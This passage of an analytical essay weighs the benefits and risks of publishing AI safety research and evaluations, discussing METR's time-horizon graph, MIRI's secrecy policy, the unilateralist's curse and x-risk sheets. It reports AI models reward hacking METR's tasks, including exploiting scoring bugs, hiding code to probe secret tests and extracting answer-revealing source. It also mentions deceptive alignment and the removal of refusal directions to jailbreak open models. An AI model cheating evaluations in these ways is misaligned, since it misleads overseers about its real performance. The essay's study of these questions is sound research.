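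He accepted that publishing does some harm by speeding up AI development. Some people will invest more when they learn how good AI is, and some researchers will fix the weaknesses they read about. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as this harm. For example, if better understanding cut risk by 30 percent, the faster development would add back 3 to 6 percent.

He gave several reasons for thinking the downside was small. People who build AI already know from experience what it can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Most of the builders' progress also came from larger and more efficient models, not from detailed knowledge of models' mistakes. He also relied on his arguments that extra effort speeds AI up less and less, and that some of the lost time is regained later.

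The first reason is incomplete, because investors are outsiders too. Christiano's ratio depends on governments and safety staff reacting more strongly to clear information than investors do. He believed they do, but had no measurements of either reaction. He also had a stake in the answer, and he acknowledged it. He said his arguments all supported the same conclusion because they were his reasons for backing the project.

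One commenter liked the general case but worried that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model that achieved it. The evaluators replied that they had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. METR's later and much better-known graph lacks this protection because it shows a separate score for each model.

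### What Christiano expected of agents

Christiano also argued that agents built from language models were an unusually safe form of AI. An early agent such as AutoGPT split a job into steps that people could read, and chose each step by predicting what a person would approve of. It didn't need a measurable goal, and such goals make reward hacking more likely, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano wrote that agents might become as useful as people "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

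Habryka disagreed. He expected companies to train agents on long, complicated tasks and reward them for the outcome, which he considered one of the worst ways to build AI that people can align. Christiano guessed that such training would add little to performance, probably less than RLHF had.

Habryka's forecast was better. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. The models understood that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. None of them was close to replacing a human professional. Even GPT-5, which came out two months later, failed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert a little over two hours.

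Clearer instructions did not reliably reduce reward hacking. In one set of figures from MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model hacked its reward 80 percent of the time with the original prompt and 95 percent of the time when the prompt also asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

The problem persisted a year later, when METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautioned that the wording of its prompts could affect how often models cheat.

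As Christiano predicted, agents write out their reasoning, divide tasks into recognisable pieces and use the same tools as people, even after training on outcomes. But he underestimated how much companies would gain from that training. His second argument is now a much weaker justification for publishing details of agent design.

His first argument still holds, and he had said that either argument alone would be enough. The reports of cheating even support the first one, because outsiders learned about a serious fault in commercial models from an organisation that tested them and published its findings. But cheating also makes the published scores less informative.

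### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

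1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean, which gives less influence to very slow attempts than an ordinary average.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the time horizon.

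If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

*Chance of success* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

If an agent has a time horizon of two hours and *b* is 1, it succeeds on 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, so its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes. These success rates are averages over different tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

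The tasks are self-contained and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check most of the answers. The people who supply the human completion times don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task would take two hours for a new employee, not for someone who has worked on the code for years.

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it then began to rise faster. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Less than two months later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had very few tasks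 long enough to tell such models apart.

By May, METR was warning that any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it treated cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of the three.

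The newest results are in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

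Statisticians and critics have examined METR's time horizon graph in detail, and the trend has held up better than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in those human times would shift a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the graph shows both as the same tenfold gain.

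A long time horizon on these tasks also does not mean that AI can do equally long pieces of ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original data, no model had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier, more realistic half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from other test scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. The extrapolation may account for some of that gap, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

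METR has also published results that made AI look less impressive. In a randomised trial in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. An organisation that only wanted to excite investors would not have published that result. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent.

### The case that the graph raises risk

In July 2026, someone who had written a task for METR's suite published an essay arguing that the graph had probably made AI more dangerous. The writer thought nearly all of METR's other work was very helpful, but had become less proud of contributing to general capability evaluations.

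The essay argued that the graph mainly helps companies and investors, who can use a reliable trend to plan, because people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do. Companies and investors profit from automation while everybody else shares the danger, so the essay concluded that information mainly useful to them shifts power in the wrong direction.

The essay's best evidence comes from Sequoia Capital, a prominent venture capital firm. In January 2026, the firm's *2026* called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR. It extended the seven-month doubling to predict that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

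This shows that investors saw the graph and found it persuasive, but Sequoia might have invested just as much without it. The same article also praises agents such as Claude Code, which the firm could judge by using them and checking their sales. According to the essay, venture capitalists follow one another, so Sequoia's enthusiasm probably brought in more money. That is likely, but nobody has estimated how much.

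The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, goes further, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to continue the curve. This would make the essay's case very strong if literally true, but the article quotes nobody at either company in support, and a company that wanted a better model for its customers would spend the money the same way.

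The evidence of benefit has a similar weakness. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the graph as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments, and recommends the graph to policymakers who have time to follow only one indicator. The essay concedes that governments seem to learn from such evidence. But a citation in a government report, like a citation by Sequoia, doesn't prove that anybody acted differently.

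A reader replied that METR released the graph on March 19, 2025, so it can't have influenced the models already on it, the latest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reader added that progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, training data and computing power, regardless of anyone's wishes.

The point about dates is correct and rules out the idea that the graph created the original trend. The point about scaling laws is much weaker. A scaling law may determine what a given amount of computing achieves, but people decide how much computing to buy, and they could be buying more because of the graph.

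The reply also leaves out the period after March 2025, when the horizon grew faster. The first three figures below come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last is converted from the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | About 210 days |
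| 2024 | About 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | About 135 days |
| Rate reported in early 2026 | About 110 days |

The graph is a poor explanation for the faster growth in 2025 that followed its publication, though it might have affected growth in 2026. Growth had already picked up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* connects the faster pace with companies' rising spending on reinforcement learning. Models released in the few months after March 2025 were also well into development by then.

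### METR's side

A METR staff member, speaking personally, answered similar worries on LessWrong and called the project "highly net positive". The staff member argued that AI companies, unlike the public, already believed AI could soon help build its own successors, and were aiming for it. In this view, the public learned from the graph what the companies already thought, and METR helped people use the information by talking to policymakers and advising companies on safety policies.

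The staff member also described what they would expect to see if the graph's main effect were to attract investment. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would contain targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. None of this seemed to be happening. These are sensible signs to look for, but they test whether attracting investment is the graph's main effect, and the graph could do net harm even if that were only its second-largest effect.

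As precautions, METR did not colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard, kept many tasks private, and discussed the risks in its original paper. It could also have published less often, sought less publicity or made a worse benchmark, but the staff member found none of these appealing. The reply includes no estimate of the downsides or benefits, so it is hard to compare with Christiano's ratio.

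The break-even model gives a rough estimate of how much extra investment the graph would have to cause to cancel out a year of METR's work. METR has about 30 staff. If they produce as much as 30 average researchers in a safety field of 1,000, a year of their work breaks even at 11 days of acceleration (30 × 0.37). If Christiano's guess about extra researchers also holds for money, AI spending would have to be 10 percent higher for a year to bring AI about 11 days closer. Spending is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so one graph would have to bring in tens of billions, which is hard to believe.

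If other people's preparation also counts, and is nine times as large as the safety field's, a 1 percent increase in spending would be enough, and a famous graph might well have raised spending by that much. But METR is trying to improve that wider preparation, so the benefits of its work would also be larger. The answer again depends on whether governments or investors respond more.

A headline score may also be less useful to competitors than the evidence behind it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep secrets, so its explanation isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to doubt Christiano's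 assumption that developers have little to learn from detailed evaluations of each other's models.

### A forecast or a target

The July essay compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip company Intel, said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it moved more slowly. The METR staff member thought a time horizon was much harder to use this way. A chip maker can plan its next generation of chips around a known component size, but an AI company can't easily work out in advance what will produce a 16-hour horizon.

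If METR's graph causes progress, companies should mention it in their internal plans and change their spending when METR publishes a surprising result. Between May and November 2026, METR could not reliably measure the best models, and progress continued anyway. This accidental test is only slight evidence against the graph causing progress, because people could extend the old line themselves and companies plan data centres years ahead.

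Comparing models' scores on METR's public tasks with their scores on private tasks of equal difficulty would show whether companies train on the tasks themselves. If they do, their models should do better on the public tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons, so training on METR's own tasks is unlikely to be the only cause of the trend.

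Little is known about what developers do. Someone writing as an employee of a leading AI company said that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, since ordinary customers don't know the scores. The employee said the companies did care about long tasks and about automating AI research, but that METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it". An employee has an obvious reason to say this, but the explanation is believable. Tasks that a program can check are convenient for both reinforcement learning and testing, so companies train their models on them and METR built its suite mostly from them. Scores would therefore rise quickly even if nobody at the companies had heard of METR, and models would still lag on judgment, as they did in November.

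The risk that a test will become a target for developers also depends on the ability it measures. No company advertises that its model is the best at planning a biological attack, so a test of that is unlikely to become a goal, although a general test of laboratory skill might. Automated AI research is a more awkward case because companies openly want it and safety researchers fear it, so a public score for that ability is useful to both groups.

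The July essay therefore recommends measuring things that developers ought to improve, such as how easily people can monitor a model, which METR also measures. If companies compete to make models easier to monitor, the models may become safer. But a company that trains hard for a good score could produce a model that only looks easy to monitor. Models have reward-hacked METR's own tasks, which is a reason to expect this.

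## Withholding research results

Researchers who can't tell whether a finding will do more good than harm can keep it private until they know more. METR kept many of its test tasks private as a precaution. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed four levels of publication for interpretability research, which let a researcher start with a small audience. But secrecy also hides a finding from people who could have used it to make AI safer, so it can also be unclear whether keeping a finding secret lowers or raises risk.

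### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

A paper on a new way to misuse AI may teach criminals how to do it and security teams how to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is larger. They make the argument in words, but it amounts to a subtraction:

*Security value of publishing = harm that defenders prevent because of it − harm that attackers cause because of it*

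A paper doesn't help attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or who can't understand it. It most helps those skilled enough to use the discovery but not to make it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this range depends on what the researchers release. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one, code helps people who couldn't write it, and a deep insight helps skilled groups that lacked only the idea. Researchers can therefore publish some parts of their work and withhold others.

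Defenders may also already know the result, or may not understand the paper. Even well-informed defenders need a remedy that works and that people will adopt. Software flaws are easier to fix than most, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. At the extreme, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help others defend against one.

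Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up. Software that detects AI output helps only partly, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

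They reached this conclusion by comparing examples rather than measuring harm, and deliberately left out the ordinary benefits of open science. Their model is also about deliberate misuse, while people who worry about safety research mostly worry that it speeds up AI. The idea of a Goldilocks zone still applies if capabilities researchers take the place of attackers. Hungry Hungry Hippos, for example, came from researchers who could build a new kind of language model but used Anthropic's interpretability work to find out what the existing ones lacked.

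Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that publishing is fine because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. Suppose five groups have the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects the others to. Each group is right that its own paper makes little difference, but the result would have stayed private if all five had held back. This is a good argument for a shared policy, but a much weaker one for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week, because withholding the result would then achieve almost nothing.

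### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but did not release the largest version, because the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. GPT-2 was a capabilities release, so the episode can help researchers judge staged release as a method, but not whether they should withhold safety research.

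Critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he said such models weren't dangerous. He later defended releasing his own team's model immediately, arguing that such models were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them to prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. They did show that a small, capable group could copy it within months. But as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the most capable wrongdoers are only part of the problem, and many others have less skill and computing power.

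OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, which is hard to rule out because the fear was that readers would mistake the text for human writing. But if the delay had been preventing a large increase in fake news, that increase should have followed the full release, and none on the feared scale was found. OpenAI therefore probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2, though the mistake delayed the full release by only nine months.

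OpenAI kept GPT-3 private and sold access to it, which protected its business as well as the public. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish, as they began to sell products. Their communications teams worried about frightening the public and helping competitors. A company's decision to withhold research is therefore poor evidence that the research was dangerous.

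### The most optimistic person decides

The Brown students could override OpenAI's decision without asking anybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one group can publish without the others' agreement, too much gets published, even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning.

Suppose several people each have the same result and want to publish it only if it will do more good than harm. Each estimates its value, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the result is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With *p* as that chance and *N* as the number of people:

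*Chance that somebody publishes* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For five people this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the person with the highest estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

| People who could publish | Result harmful by one standard deviation | Result harmful by two |
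|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The table overstates the problem if people share the same mistakes. Five colleagues who have read the same papers and trust the same forecasts may behave more like one person than five. One of them is then less likely to act against the others' judgment, but the group is also less likely to notice if it is wrong.

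Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This often helps, but they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is the very thing in dispute.
- Each person can demand stronger evidence, on the assumption that everybody else has judged the result harmful. In one version of the model, four people should publish only if the result looks beneficial by at least a full standard deviation. The chance that one of them publishes the harmful result then falls from 50 to 9 percent.
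- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, a rule the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or try to guess how a vote would go.

A majority vote among the five people in the example would approve the harmful result only 3 percent of the time. American biology researchers set a precedent for group decisions in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing.

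The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block publication. If a result is beneficial by one standard deviation and any of five colleagues can veto it, they will wrongly suppress it 58 percent of the time. An AI safety organisation that lets every worried employee stop a paper is still subject to the curse, but it will err towards withholding useful results instead of publishing harmful ones.

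Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so some extra boldness helped. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, which makes excessive boldness more likely. That seems right for AI research, where researchers build a reputation by publishing findings and gain nothing by withholding them.

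### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then led by Soares, announced that it would keep most of its research private. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) calls the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results were released only if someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI research.

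Some of the secrecy predated the policy. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to put people with similar projects in touch.

In its new research, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters. It wanted a foundation for AI that people could understand and align from the start, and to clear up what it saw as deep confusion about basic ideas such as "optimization".

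MIRI couldn't tell whether success in its alignment research would also make AI more capable. Its insights might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that shows how large the error in a result could be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers faster, so MIRI thought a similar insight about alignment would be safe to publish. But the insights might instead resemble probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI thought it might take five or ten years to find out which of the two a new insight resembled.

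MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose side effects they hadn't yet thought through, and said they could think more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI didn't think outsiders would lose much, because its ideas were still half-formed. It compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

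MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It also thought other people might waste time repeating its work. But it predicted that its research would still go significantly faster overall.

### How the secret research turned out

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly. Soares did not know whether the team had done the research badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

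This doesn't prove that secrecy slowed the work down, since ambitious research usually fails and MIRI might have done even worse in public. One MIRI employee later said that a research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been absolutely the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. But secrecy made it harder to learn from the failure. Soares had three possible explanations, and the outside researchers who might have worked out which were right had not seen the work. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some areas or why it did or didn't work. Somebody with a similar idea today may spend years repeating MIRI's mistake.

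Publishing was probably less dangerous than MIRI feared. In 2018 it had reasoned that if deep learning (the use of large neural networks) was already close to producing AGI, its own work was unlikely to affect capabilities much. Deep learning has driven AI progress since then. MIRI's alternative to deep learning might still have contained something useful to capabilities researchers, but they have not needed it.

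In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made it more hopeful that governments might act. These reasons have little to do with whether the secrecy was a mistake.

### What secrecy cost a later team

The clearest account of the drawbacks of withholding results comes from a small team that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023, after the main project had failed. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa, a team member, calls the team's approach to secrecy overly cautious. The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would help capabilities research as well as alignment. If they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, that way of thinking might spread through the field and eventually reach OpenAI.

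Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group, but could share their own as they saw fit. They couldn't easily tell which ideas were his, because the project was meant to teach them to think as he did. Before sharing anything, they would have had to trace which ideas it came from, so they had a strong reason to share nothing.

When the team finally discussed its work with an outside researcher, Kwa heard about enough problems that he would have left earlier if he had known. Soares also kept most of his own detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities insights, so the people best placed to develop them for safety never heard them. Kwa thought full access would have made the project more likely to succeed, though he wasn't sure it would have succeeded.

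Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, disagreed about the rules, which he found basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, though he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He blamed communication problems with Soares, which were only partly due to secrecy, for roughly halving the team's speed. Nobody on the team had much research experience, and Soares had only reluctantly agreed to give the team some of his time.

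One member later very roughly estimated the risk of spreading Soares's approach. The member guessed a 15 percent chance that it would be useful for capabilities. If it was, the chance that it would spread was perhaps 15 percent if the team was careful and 50 percent if they talked to many people without publishing. By these estimates, being careful lowered the chance of harm from about 7.5 percent to about 2 percent.

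The break-even model shows how large the harm from sharing a result would have to be to justify withholding it. Suppose, for illustration, that sharing the result would have saved ten researchers six months each. That is five researcher-years, or about 1.8 days of work by a field of 1,000 people. If sharing it had a 5 percent chance of bringing dangerous AI forward, it would have to do so by more than five weeks to justify that loss. A very important insight might have that effect, but a typical result from an inexperienced team would not.

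Kwa suggested that such teams should work openly until they start to produce impressive results, and then go private. This resembles Soares's own advice for interpretability, and it lets researchers get criticism when they need it most. The approach depends on breakthroughs arriving gradually enough for people to notice in time, which Kwa thought likely. Conjecture, an AI safety company, expected some of its alignment projects to produce findings that could bring AGI sooner, so it chose a policy aimed specifically at those findings.

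### Why it is hard to tell whether secrecy worked

If a researcher withholds a finding and no harm follows, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented a disaster or the finding was harmless, useless, or a safety advance that would have helped everyone. The researcher knows what the finding was, but not what other people would have done with it.

Publishing research produces at least some evidence about its effects. People could trace Anthropic's work on induction heads through later model designs and argue about how much it had contributed. They could also compare OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 with what happened after it released the full model in November 2019. Nobody can do the same for MIRI's unpublished research, so an organisation that is far too secretive may never find out that it is.

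If someone else later discovers and publishes a withheld result, the researchers who withheld it can see how long they delayed its publication and whether the harm they expected occurred. The delay may be only a few weeks, as it probably would have been for chain of thought had it been withheld.

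## How well researchers foresee the effects of their own work

A researcher who decides whether to publish a finding based on whether it seems net positive is making a forecast. Nobody has scored a set of such forecasts against what later happened to the risk from AI. But there is evidence about related skills. Some researchers have written down how their work might do harm, and others have studied how well computer scientists anticipate side effects or predict how their own papers will be received.

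### A questionnaire for safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika attached a questionnaire to their 2022 paper for researchers to fill in about their own work. They call it an x-risk sheet, after "existential risk", the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. The sheet requires no experiments, unlike their rule about measuring safety and capability separately.

The questionnaire has 15 questions, of which seven need written answers and eight are checkboxes. The first eight questions are about the intended benefit. For example, authors describe a future disaster that the work might prevent, and tick a box if using the work would sacrifice a lot of performance, since competition might then stop companies from adopting it. The next six are about side effects on capabilities. Authors have to name a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". They also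 tick boxes if it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study, or if it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, planning and following clear instructions. The last question is for doubts and clarifications.

When researchers are asked to name a way in which their work does harm, "none" is an awkward answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers, including some of their own, and one sheet reports an effect that few readers would have expected from a study of morality. The paper introduced text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 produced text more efficiently, and Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that this "contributes to general capabilities research". They considered the contribution minor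 because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

The main weakness of the sheet is that authors can fill it in without giving a probability, a size or a date, so a prediction that a method "might speed up AI" can never turn out to be wrong.

### The sheet for representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, published a completed sheet along with a new method. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both on the team, so the people who designed the form were also using it. The method finds a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponds to an idea such as honesty:

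1. Give the model many statements, and ask it to pretend to be an honest person for some and a dishonest person for others.
2. Record the model's internal activity each time.
3. Pair up the recordings, subtract one from the other, and find the direction in which the differences vary most.
4. Use this direction to check whether the model is being honest, or push the model's activity along it to make the model more honest.

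On the sheet, the team argued that the method improves safety more than capabilities because the "underlying model is fixed and has its behavior nudged". That is mostly fair, although one version of the method trains small add-on components, for only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

The rest of the paper makes the answer look less complete. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. Ren and colleagues later found that scores on this test correlate closely with capability across models, though this doesn't show that the method made any model more capable. Zou and colleagues' appendix also includes prompts for using the method on ordinary tests of science, common sense and reading comprehension, which the written answers on the sheet don't mention. Scores for general ability before and after applying the method would have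 been better evidence than the word "fixed".

The team named complacency as the potential harm. People might worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own, and companies or countries might then race harder. This concern is sensible, but in the same sheet the team writes that "we now have traction on deceptive alignment" and calls the problem historically the most intractable of its kind. Readers who believed the claim of traction would have a reason to worry less.

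The written answers don't mention misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung later warned that such methods make misuse easier. In one of its own prompts, the team asked a model to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character. Since 2024, people have used a closely related technique to make openly available chat models answer harmful requests, by finding and removing the internal activity behind their refusals. There have also been protective uses, such as "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is about to produce something harmful.

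The forecast about capabilities has held up fairly well, because these later uses change how a model behaves more than what it can do. The sheet doesn't mention the misuse, but the team may still have thought of it, since the form requires only one way the work could do harm.

### The sheet for a framework without any code

Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, used the same form for a very different kind of paper, one with no experiments and no new AI method. They argue that AI can't be aligned with human values in general while individuals, organisations, nations and the world as a whole want conflicting things. Their example is social media moderation, where a company can obey every national law and still profit from posts that divide a country.

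When asked how their work might speed up capabilities, the researchers answered that it does so only as any comprehensive model of society might, by helping people think about how to fit technology into it, which is hard to dispute. They also thought hostile governments or groups could use the framework to set AI systems against each other or steer them all towards one bad goal. They dismissed this danger because malicious people "already know how to sow discord and evil", while well-meaning people still have to learn the lesson.

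This may be true, but they offer no evidence for it, and people who publish a framework have an interest in believing it. They consider malicious people who already understand the idea and well-meaning people who don't, but they leave out malicious people who don't understand it yet, the group Shevlane and Dafoe would worry about most. A short conceptual paper probably made little difference to anyone's plans, good or bad. The sheet has no place to record this, because none of its questions covers the chance that the work will have no effect.

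### What authors wrote when a conference required it

Only people who already care about AI risk are likely to fill in an x-risk sheet. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both harms and benefits. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

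In about 10 percent of the papers, researchers effectively opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement did not apply. The organisers allowed this for very theoretical work, and it happened in 25 percent of theory papers but only 2 percent of applications papers. The median statement was 138 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. The GPT-3 statement dealt mainly with misuse, fairness and energy use. The speed of AI progress was not a main topic, although Christiano later described the training of GPT-3 as the clearest case of safety-minded people accelerating AI.

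Neither of the two main studies of the statements reports how often authors named harms. Ashurst and colleagues instead counted words, and found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared in 60 percent of statements and synonyms of "limitation" in 37 percent. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a harm without using any of these words.

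Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes.

| What the statement discussed | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Who might be affected | 64.3% |
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias or fairness | 24% |
| Who should act to prevent harm | 24% |
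| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| When the effects might come | 10.3% |
| The environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6.3% |

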